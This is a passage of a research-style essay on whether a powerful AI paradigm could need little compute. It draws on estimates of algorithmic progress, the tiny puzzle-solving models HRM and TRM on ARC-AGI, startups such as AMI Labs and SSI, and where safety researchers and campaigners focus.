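The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency because Llama 3.1-405B used a lot of compute for its capabilities. Josephson says the figures are for the final training runs, so they exclude earlier experiments. Some people also doubt the number of hours DeepSeek reported.

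Even if the figure of 2.788 million chip-hours is right, the training run was large. A thousand chips would need almost four months to complete it, and ten would need 32 years. Josephson adds that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most, such as mixture of experts, are compute-dependent. The case therefore shows that a well-funded company can get close to the frontier with fewer and weaker chips, but it is little evidence that a small group could. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the bans on chips, not money.

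### How Byrnes reads the record

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues to explain why he doubts the popular story of steady algorithmic progress. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year.

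He puts the rest of the progress in other categories. Developers lengthened models' context windows and collected better data. They also introduced kinds of training, such as trial and error on problems with checkable answers, whose value is hard to express as compute savings. Other engineers made programs run faster on particular chips. That work matters, but its gains are limited because a program can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity.

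Byrnes suspects that companies' own estimates count some of this engineering twice. If a company buys more chips, problems connecting them might reduce the usable share of their speed from 60 to 40 percent. When its engineers bring the share back to 60 percent, the company may record a 50 percent improvement in algorithms, but an outsider would see only that it has more chips.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small LLM that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost of reaching that level fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to see whether his account could fit the total, and he didn't measure them.

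He is mainly interested in how quickly a new paradigm would improve. Greenblatt expects the first version to waste a lot of compute and engineers to need years to make it efficient. If LLM developers found a nearly efficient version of the transformer soon after its invention, that is a reason to think the developers of a new paradigm might do the same. A gain of less than tenfold in eight years is far from the thousandfold gain Greenblatt has in mind.

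However, this argument only covers progress made after the transformer arrived. People had trained language models with LSTMs for years before that, and by Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, transformers would have needed several hundred times less compute at large scale. Byrnes can reply that the transformer was a different approach, and that his claim is only about refining an existing one. But if the first brain-like system uses an early design that is later replaced, as the LSTM was, it could still be hundreds of times less efficient than what comes later. Byrnes calls the analogy with LLMs weak evidence and notes that he has no experience of training them.

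### What discovery has cost

Barnett's catalogue, the source of the figure for the transformer's experiments, is a more direct record of discovery. It lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the training runs reported in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

Nine of the 36, a quarter, took a negligible number of operations. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check the result, because the mathematics guarantees that it will be the same. Most of the others took more compute, but often not much:

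| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Time on one gaming card at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits words into pieces | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 days |
| Transformer (2017) | network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 days |
| AdamW (2018) | adjusts the weights | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 days |
| RMSNorm (2019) | simplifies normalisation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 20 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | uses chip memory better | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 90 days |

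Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used for an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

This doesn't prove that new ideas have become harder to find. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware used more operations, and people with a large cluster have little reason to use less compute. The compute used in the largest training runs also grew faster, about fivefold a year, so a typical innovation takes a shrinking fraction of it.

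Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody had been able to use more operations than GPT-2's training took, and about half if nobody had been able to use more than eight H100s. He thinks these figures overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers under one would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. If the growth continues until 2028, a typical innovation that needs a significant amount of compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and typical hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels might slow research down.

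All the totals, including the transformer's, leave out failed experiments and earlier research. The catalogue also omits later tests in larger models, everything outside pretraining, and most secret work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Barnett therefore describes his totals as a lower bound on the compute people used. A more careful researcher might have managed with less, so the totals don't show the minimum compute needed.

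Counting innovations also gives minor ones the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the progress to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The compute needed to discover the transformer would have fitted easily under either cap. The Chinchilla correction required many very large training runs, according to Byrnes, which helps explain why developers took until 2022 to find their mistake.

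### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A laboratory with few chips might compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far this is possible. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, but the question matters just as much for a small human team.

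They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as their prices changed:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. They can largely replace each other if σ is above 1 and are complements if it is below 1. When σ is near 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. With a σ of 2.58, for example, a company would use about 28 percent more compute per employee if wages rose 10 percent relative to the price of compute.

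Whitfill and Wu's estimate from this equation is 2.58, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes. But they worried that raw operations are the wrong thing to count, because realistic experiments grow as models grow. So they also estimated how many experiments near the size of its largest models a company could run, by dividing its research compute by its training compute. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace large experiments at all.

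The two versions give opposite answers because they imply opposite price trends. In both, companies spent a falling share of their research budgets on wages. The first version uses the price of a computing operation, which fell sharply relative to wages, so companies appear to be switching to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so companies appear to be paying more and more for something they can't do without.

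The data can't show which version is right. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices another way. In autumn 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* both cited Whitfill and Wu but left open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back.

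Whether new algorithms need large compute depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can trust a test at a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many. According to Josephson, the researcher Tom Davidson has argued that they can often trust such tests, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can now afford to experiment at the frontier. Josephson answers that the meaning of "small" has changed, since a test on a few hundred H100s is small for a leading company but hardly anyone else can run one.

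### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

An algorithm can take little compute to discover but need a lot before it becomes very useful. Mixture of experts dates from 1991, but Sanderson and colleagues place its largest benefits in training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Multi-query attention saved no training compute when it was introduced in 2019. It made a model generate text up to 12 times faster by saving memory, but this became important only once models had grown much larger. Epoch AI writes that training a model on people's ratings of its answers would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very useful with GPT-4.

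For ideas like these, Barnett's catalogue records the compute used for a first demonstration. Finding out which ideas will also work in a large model takes more compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said in a remark quoted by Epoch AI that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A university group can produce promising ideas but may need a company to find out which of them work at large scale.

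This sorting sometimes takes less compute than one might expect. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, chips from 2017. That was enough to show that the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, although they already knew which two designs to compare.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what scale dependence means for efforts to slow AI research. One proposed treaty would stop training runs from growing and also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall came from growing runs, it would slow down once they stopped growing, and restrictions on research would be less necessary. Using earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that algorithms improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if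 the measure follows the growth of compute, but only 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Forethought expects government efforts to hold back new algorithms to fail if training runs keep growing, because large runs make good ideas easy to notice. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a crude version in 2026 might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and somebody would surely spot it.

Forethought is less sure how far the pattern extends beyond pretraining. It thinks reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, probably depends on scale too, but it finds no conclusive evidence. Larger runs might also lead to improvements unlike any found so far, in which case past improvements would be a poor guide to future ones.

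### Whether a low-compute paradigm would follow the pattern

A low-compute paradigm would by definition produce its gains in small training runs, so Forethought's reason for worrying less about research would not apply to it. Stopping the growth of training runs would limit what people can get out of a transformer, but it would not constrain an algorithm that reaches human level with the 2 × 10²² FLOP implied by Byrnes's estimate. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in about a month, so even the strict hardware cap that Barnett considered would allow the whole training run.

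Discovery would probably take little compute too if Byrnes is right about the final system. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, research on LLMs takes a lot of compute because experiments have to keep up with the size of the largest models. If the finished system needs only 2 × 10²² FLOP, a start-up with 1,000 H100s at peak speed could run a full-sized experiment in under six hours. But if Greenblatt is right that the first working version will need a thousand times more, each experiment would take the same start-up almost eight months. A shortage of compute could then slow the discovery of a paradigm that needs hardly any compute once people understand it.

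LLM research so far gives little sign that large efficiency gains remain to be found at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of about 20-fold over a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and Patel and Han found about 15-fold over six years at 10¹⁹ FLOP, mostly from better data. Byrnes doesn't expect his paradigm to depend on training data, so the gains from data are not a precedent for that paradigm.

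On the other hand, few well-funded developers were looking for methods that need little compute. Barnett's catalogue contains only ideas that went into two families of large LLMs, and a company planning very large training runs will favour a method that keeps improving with more compute over one that does well at small scale and then levels off. Sanderson and colleagues cite research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers in small models, yet developers abandoned them. That was the right choice for LLMs, but the same habit could lead developers to drop a method whose main advantage is that it works with little compute. Barnett suggests that strict compute caps might change these incentives by pushing researchers towards ideas that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small systems. Caps meant to contain large runs could therefore speed up the development of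 a low-compute paradigm.

A brain-like algorithm might also depend on scale, but within a lower range. It might look worthless at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a gaming card can run in a day and a half, and become impressive only near 10²². Researchers who work with toy models would then miss it, though testing it at full size wouldn't require a data centre. At the 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, one full-sized test would cost around $13,000. A university group could pay for a few of these. A thousand would cost $13 million, which is too much for most university groups but not for a well-funded start-up.

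## Small systems and companies looking for a new paradigm

A low-compute paradigm might already exist in a crude form. The best-known candidates are two small networks from 2025 that solve visual puzzles, and both seemed to beat LLMs thousands of times their size. Several new companies, with billions of dollars from investors, are also looking for an alternative to LLMs. Their work helps test whether research on new paradigms needs little compute and whether people overlook it.

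### Coloured grids

Both networks became known for their scores on ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should help a program very little.

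People find the ARC-AGI puzzles fairly easy. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average online worker solved 77 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in the original version, ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. About 75 percent of people who try one solve it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, publishes some puzzles and keeps others offline so that developers can't train on them. So a score on the public puzzles is not directly comparable with a score on the hidden ones.

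### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) comes from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. It has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. R1 reasons by writing out its steps in words. HRM does its reasoning in internal numbers and then produces the whole answer grid at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, say they took the idea from the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. HRM works like this:

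1. The program converts the puzzle grid into numbers, x.
2. A fast module revises its working state, z_L, twice. It uses x and the current state of a slow module: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x).
3. The slow module revises its own state once, using the fast module's result: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).
4. After two of these cycles, the program reads a proposed answer from z_H.
5. An outer loop feeds both states back in for another pass, up to 16 times.

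During training, the program compares its answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights. It traces each error back through only the last step of each module, which saves a lot of memory.

HRM had only about 1,000 puzzles to learn from, so its developers created up to 1,000 variants of each by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring the grids. At test time, HRM attempts all the variants of a puzzle. The program then undoes the changes in the answers and submits the two most common ones.

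Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5 percent for o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, at its "high" setting. But HRM's score was on the public puzzles, while o3-mini's was on the hidden set, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the harder test. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent when the foundation ran it on 100 hidden puzzles. HRM therefore did no better than o3-mini on comparable puzzles, although a difference of 2.5 points on 100 puzzles means little.

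On the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 percent. Scores below 5 percent on that test are generally not meaningful.

HRM was still very cheap for what it did. The foundation's ARC-AGI-1 run took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50, including training.

### What produced HRM's score

ARC Prize then changed parts of HRM to find out which mattered. The two-speed design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of HRM in the same training setup, even though nobody had tuned the transformer.

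The outer loop was far more important. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both had only one pass at test time.

Much of HRM's score also came from training on the test puzzles. Its training data included the example pairs from all 400 evaluation puzzles, though not the test answers. Training on those 400 puzzles alone, without the other 560, reduced the score only from 41 to 31 percent. HRM had therefore learned mostly the rules of those particular puzzles, and much less about solving such puzzles in general.

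When HRM produces an answer, its input is the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, without the example pairs. It has learned during training which rule belongs to which label, so a user has to train it again before it can be used on a new puzzle.

HRM is relevant to Byrnes's argument because, unlike a released LLM, it stores each new rule in its weights. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize describes this as a very different way of training and notes that networks trained this way are extremely small for their scores. One of them, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and solves 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1. But learning one puzzle did little to help HRM with others, so it shows hardly any sign of building new concepts on other new ones, as Byrnes requires.

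### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, thought HRM was more complicated than it needed to be. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two modules with a single network of two layers and about 7 million parameters. TRM keeps track of the question x, its current answer y, and a set of working notes z. The network revises the notes six times and then the answer once:

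z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

TRM goes through this sequence three times before the training program checks its answer, and it can repeat the process up to 16 times to improve that answer. The program traces errors back through the entire last sequence, while HRM's traces them only through the final steps. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, tracing errors through the entire sequence was alone enough to raise TRM's score from 56.5 to 87.4 percent. Using one network instead of two added about 5 points.

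Jolicoeur-Martineau also dropped the comparison with the brain. Wang and colleagues had found that activity in HRM's slow module was about three times as varied as in its fast one, and that the corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex was about 2.25. They acknowledged that this was only a correlation. TRM did better without the two modules, so the resemblance probably had little to do with HRM's success. This doesn't count against Byrnes's view, because he expects researchers to work out the cortex's actual algorithm, and HRM borrowed only a loose idea from the cortex.

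| System | Parameters | Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, developers' test | 27 million | public | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| HRM, ARC Prize's test | 27 million | hidden | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, developer's test | 7 million | public | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | hidden | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | undisclosed | hidden | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | hidden | 37.0% | 4.9% |
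| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | hidden | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Training TRM for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s. At the chips' peak speed, that is 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/500,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. The compute would have cost roughly $700 at the 2025 price used earlier for a human lifetime's computation. A gaming card could do the same training in five months.

TRM is larger than its parameter count suggests. Like HRM, it learns a label of 512 numbers for every variant of every puzzle. With 960 puzzles and about 1,000 variants of each, the labels total about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network itself contains.

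*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns that a recursive model with few parameters doesn't necessarily need proportionately little computation to run. TRM runs its network 21 times in each attempt to improve an answer, makes 16 attempts, and repeats this for about 1,000 variants of the puzzle, or about 336,000 runs in total. But the network is so small that a gaming graphics card at full speed could do them all in about a minute.

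Making TRM larger didn't help. Its Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 79.5 percent when it had four layers and fewer revisions. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises its few training examples, but says she has no theory to back this up. More data might solve the problem. But until somebody shows that a larger TRM can do more, there is little reason to see TRM as an early version of a general system.

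### Why one kind of puzzle isn't enough

HRM and TRM did have striking results on other puzzles. On the hard Sudoku set, HRM scored 55 percent and the best version of TRM scored 87.4 percent, while the LLMs that Wang and colleagues tried solved none. But an ordinary Sudoku program can solve these puzzles without learning anything. Wang and colleagues used one to measure the puzzles' difficulty by counting how often it had to guess.

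The version of TRM that did best at Sudoku scored zero on a set of large mazes. A version with a different kind of layer solved 85.3 percent of the mazes, but only 74.7 percent of the Sudoku puzzles. Each task needed its own training run. Neither HRM nor TRM can hold a conversation or write a program. Both give only one fixed answer to a question, so they don't suit tasks with many good answers.

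HRM and TRM are therefore specialized systems like AlphaFold 2, not general ones like LLMs. The technical claim is about general systems, which have to handle tasks that nobody prepared them for.

Large models also overtook the small ones quickly. Grok 4 was already well ahead when Jolicoeur-Martineau published her results in October 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's own results table included a score of 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, requires the solver to work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it in September, using ARC Prize's Standard harness, the common software that connects models to the test. HRM and TRM, as published, can't take that test because they only turn one grid into another.

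Research on small recursive models has continued. *BDH-CQ* (2026), for example, combines recurrent reasoning with in-context learning, in which a model works out what to do from the examples it is given. HRM lacks this ability. But there is still no sign of a small system that beats frontier models on a broad task, such as writing software or answering questions across many subjects.

### Companies that want to replace LLMs

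Some prominent researchers have left large companies because they think LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. The company is developing world models, which learn to predict how a physical environment will change, including in response to their own actions. These models build on a design that LeCun introduced in 2022, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next and ignores details such as individual pixels.

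In March 2026, AMI raised about $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). It had about a dozen employees at the time. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the money will help pay for compute and staff, but mentions no specific chip deal. It also reports that AMI plans to release code openly. If AMI found a powerful method that needed little compute, others might soon be able to use it.

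David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build "superlearners", programs that learn skills by trial and error in simulated environments, without relying on human text. This is close to Byrnes's example of a system that learns from scratch. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply it with Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's new generation.

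Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Of these companies, SSI comes closest to the small, secretive team in Byrnes's argument. It had about 20 employees in 2025, and Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals. SSI has said little about its methods, but Sutskever says the work centres on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

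SSI also wants a great deal of compute. Nvidia invested in the company in July 2026, and one unnamed source put the amount at several billion dollars. SSI, which had previously used Google's chips, says the deal will increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion in total by August and that a first product might be close.

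The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs to build models of three-dimensional space. In September 2026, the company announced that it would become part of AMD, a chip company that competes with Nvidia, saying it needed to scale up its work and get "closer to the hardware" (World Labs, 2026).

### Who has noticed

Work on new paradigms is not obscure. AMI, Ineffable and SSI have raised about $9 billion between them, and their founders are among the best-known people in AI. HRM came from a much less famous company, yet posts about it on X drew over 4 million views. ARC Prize published an analysis of HRM about two months after its paper appeared. TRM won first place among the papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). As of November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cited about a dozen papers on models of this kind.

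But people noticed HRM because it scored impressively on a famous test. If Byrnes is right that a real breakthrough will seem irrelevant until late, it won't have such a score while there is still plenty of time to prepare. The excitement about HRM also centred on its brain-inspired design, which ablation experiments showed contributed little. Most small projects never receive that kind of scrutiny.

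SSI shows that a famous company can keep its methods almost entirely secret. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), SSI hadn't given a public demonstration in two years, and Nvidia invested only after getting rare access to its research. Investors may therefore know more about a new paradigm than safety researchers or governments do. Their investment is evidence that they expect something from this work, but it doesn't mean that anyone is preparing for the risks.

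### How much compute the new companies want

The companies' plans are evidence against the idea that a new paradigm will need little compute. Sutskever says he has research worth scaling and wants a large Nvidia computer to do it, even though he also says that AI has moved from an age of scaling to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. His plan fits Greenblatt's expectation that the first version of a new paradigm will waste a lot of compute.

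These companies can afford very large training runs. At the 2025 price of compute, a billion dollars buys about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4. A tenth of that would pay for a run well above the European threshold.

However, companies that raise billions of dollars are a biased sample of those looking for a new paradigm. A founder who expected to need only ten H100s would have no reason to ask for a billion dollars. Investors may add to the bias. Nvidia has invested in AMI, Ineffable and SSI, and Google has invested in Ineffable and SSI. Nvidia and Google both sell computing power, so they have a reason to favour research that will use a lot of it. Raising billions also doesn't prove that a company's method needs that much computing power, since the company may want chips to run more experiments at once or to serve future customers.

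TRM is more like the research Byrnes has in mind. Jolicoeur-Martineau developed it with limited resources, partly from Canadian research organisations, and published the method for anyone to use. There are too many projects of that size for anyone to track, and few of them announce a funding round.

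## Where researchers and campaigners direct their attention

Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals people want them to have), safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to artificial superintelligence. He includes nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and at the best-known grant-makers, policy institutes and government safety bodies. If he is right, very few people are preparing for AI methods that need little computing power. But his guess does not show that large training runs are the reason.

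### Twenty posts

The 95 percent isn't based on a count. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes opening the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post their work. He scrolled through 20 posts before he found one that neither dealt with today's LLMs nor assumed that LLMs will scale to ASI. If a share q of all posts dealt with something else, the chance of seeing none of them in 20 would be

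(1 − q)²⁰

This probability is 36 percent if q is 5 percent, 12 percent if q is 10 percent, and about 1 percent if q is 20 percent. So what Byrnes saw fits his guess, but it would also be unsurprising if twice as many posts as he guessed were about other things. His sample also counts posts rather than people, and a week's posts may all respond to the same news.

Byrnes's test also does not distinguish between people who study LLMs and people who believe LLMs will become ASI. Greenblatt doubts that ASI will come from scaled-up LLMs, yet his organisation, Redwood Research, works on keeping LLM-based systems under control. Someone can study LLMs simply because these systems exist and are already causing trouble.

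Byrnes partly anticipates this. He says that many of these people, if asked directly, agree that AI algorithms may change a lot before ASI, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't. This version of the complaint, about how people plan, is more convincing than the 95 percent figure but much harder to measure.

### What nobody has counted

A better test would be to sort safety papers, jobs or grants by the type of AI system they deal with, but nobody appears to have published such a breakdown.

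The closest thing to a measure of where researchers direct their attention is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025 and groups research by agenda, meaning a shared aim or method. Its chapter *Black-box safety* is about understanding and controlling the behaviour of current models. Six of the agendas in that chapter account for 43 papers, including 16 on adjusting models after pretraining and 12 on using existing models to align later ones. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people, mostly at the companies that build the models, work in some sense on improving models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs.

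These numbers show that work on current models is a large part of the field, but not how large. The categories mostly describe methods, so a reader can't separate LLM research from the rest. The review also leaves out policy, where the claim that large training runs draw attention away from low-compute risks matters most.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and full-time staff, but divides them only into technical and non-technical. One commenter thought dozens of organisations were missing from the list.

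Some researchers work on the safety of other paradigms. Byrnes, for example, studies the brain to learn how a brain-like AGI might come to care about people. In December 2025 he published a post called *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, and the title suggests he thinks few people are working on the problem. A reward function is the part of a program that scores an AI's behaviour so that the AI can learn from the scores.

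### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers in general have less confidence in scaling than Byrnes attributes to safety researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. The chapter on AGI reports that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

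TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presents the 76 percent figure as the view of all 475 people who took the survey, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. According to AAAI (2025), slightly over 55 percent answered the questions about reasoning and 31 percent those about robots and other AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the figure is 76 percent of about 150 to 260 people. About two-thirds of the whole sample worked mainly in universities and a fifth were students, so the survey provides little information about the companies that train the largest models.

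The question was about all current approaches, not just LLMs, and it didn't mention compute. Someone who answered "unlikely" may believe that the next paradigm will need even larger data centres. The report came out in March 2025, before LLM agents made most of the progress that surprised Byrnes, so the same people might answer differently now.

Even so, many AI researchers expect human-level reasoning to require something other than a bigger LLM. Among those who answered the questions about reasoning, 62 percent thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. If Byrnes is right about safety researchers, the people who expect a new paradigm are largely separate from those who worry about AI catastrophe.

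Large runs aren't the only subject competing for attention. In the same survey, 75 percent of those who answered chose misinformation as one of the most pressing ethical challenges, and 59 percent chose privacy. The report's panel describes a similar, older dispute, in which some critics accuse AI companies of emphasising extreme future dangers partly to divert attention from the harm the companies already cause. The panel doubts that companies benefit from saying their technology will end humanity, but agrees that present harms deserve attention. It thinks that splitting into two camps will do little to address either present harms or future dangers.

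### Capability work under safety names

Byrnes also complains that public campaigns focus far too much on LLMs. He expects this focus to help the researchers he worries about most, those trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful. They can tell campaigners that they don't like LLMs either and are on the same side.

Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of in this line of research already describes it in safety terms. He publicly objected when one researcher used the word "controllability" for work on getting past the limits of LLMs. He gives another example for "robustness", and says others use "adaptability" and even "interpretability" in the same way. He thinks these people are sincere but mistaken, and that they will convince their colleagues and government regulators too.

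A claim that a new design is more controllable than an LLM may well be accurate, but it gives a campaigner no easy way to tell whether the design makes the world safer. A system that more reliably does what its user wants is more controllable, but it is also more useful and therefore more capable.

But these examples only show how researchers describe their work. Byrnes doesn't name a campaign group that has endorsed a search for a new paradigm, or a politician who has funded one because of opposition to LLMs. The claim that campaigners and politicians will support such a search is a prediction, but a plausible one, since researchers looking for money have every reason to present their work as the safe alternative.

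Byrnes thinks it is worthwhile to warn the public about AI in general, without concentrating on LLMs. He expects such warnings to delay AGI only slightly, but to bring support for safety research.

### What the campaigners asked for

Whether campaigns overlook small-scale research depends on what they ask for, and their demands have changed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter. According to Longterm Wiki, the letter called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Debate series*, an introduction to a set of essays on pausing AI, puts the number of signatures at 30,000.

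The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" describes ability, so taken literally it would cover any system that powerful, even one trained on a gaming card. In practice, only a few companies could build such a system in 2023. Researchers with toy models could have kept working during the pause, because their systems were far less capable than GPT-4. If Byrnes is right that a new paradigm will look unimpressive until shortly before ASI, a rule based on ability would not apply to it until very late.

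The institute's next big letter came in October 2025, four months after Byrnes published his complaint. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The letter doesn't mention LLMs or large training runs, and its ban would apply to a small team that built a superintelligence with ten H100s. It would be hard to decide when an experiment with a small network counts as "developing superintelligence", and Byrnes expects that the researchers themselves won't know until late.

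*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, focuses instead on automated AI development. Its signatories want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. They call for an international effort to create the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

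The signatories mainly worry that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and that progress will then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. The letter doesn't specify an amount of compute. Thousands of LLM agents searching for a better learning algorithm in a company's data centre would clearly count as automated AI development, even if each experiment used very little compute. So the letter covers one route to a low-compute paradigm, and on Greenblatt's estimates that route accounts for about half the chance of a sudden jump.

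It probably doesn't cover the other route, in which a person with a few graphics cards finds the algorithm. That work isn't fully automated, and it isn't at what most people would call the frontier. The signatories also want to build on existing efforts to monitor the release of frontier models, which suggests that they have large companies in mind. It is unclear whether a graduate student who rents a coding agent to run experiments would be covered. The research is partly automated, but an agreement among the leading companies would affect it only if they restricted how customers use their agents.

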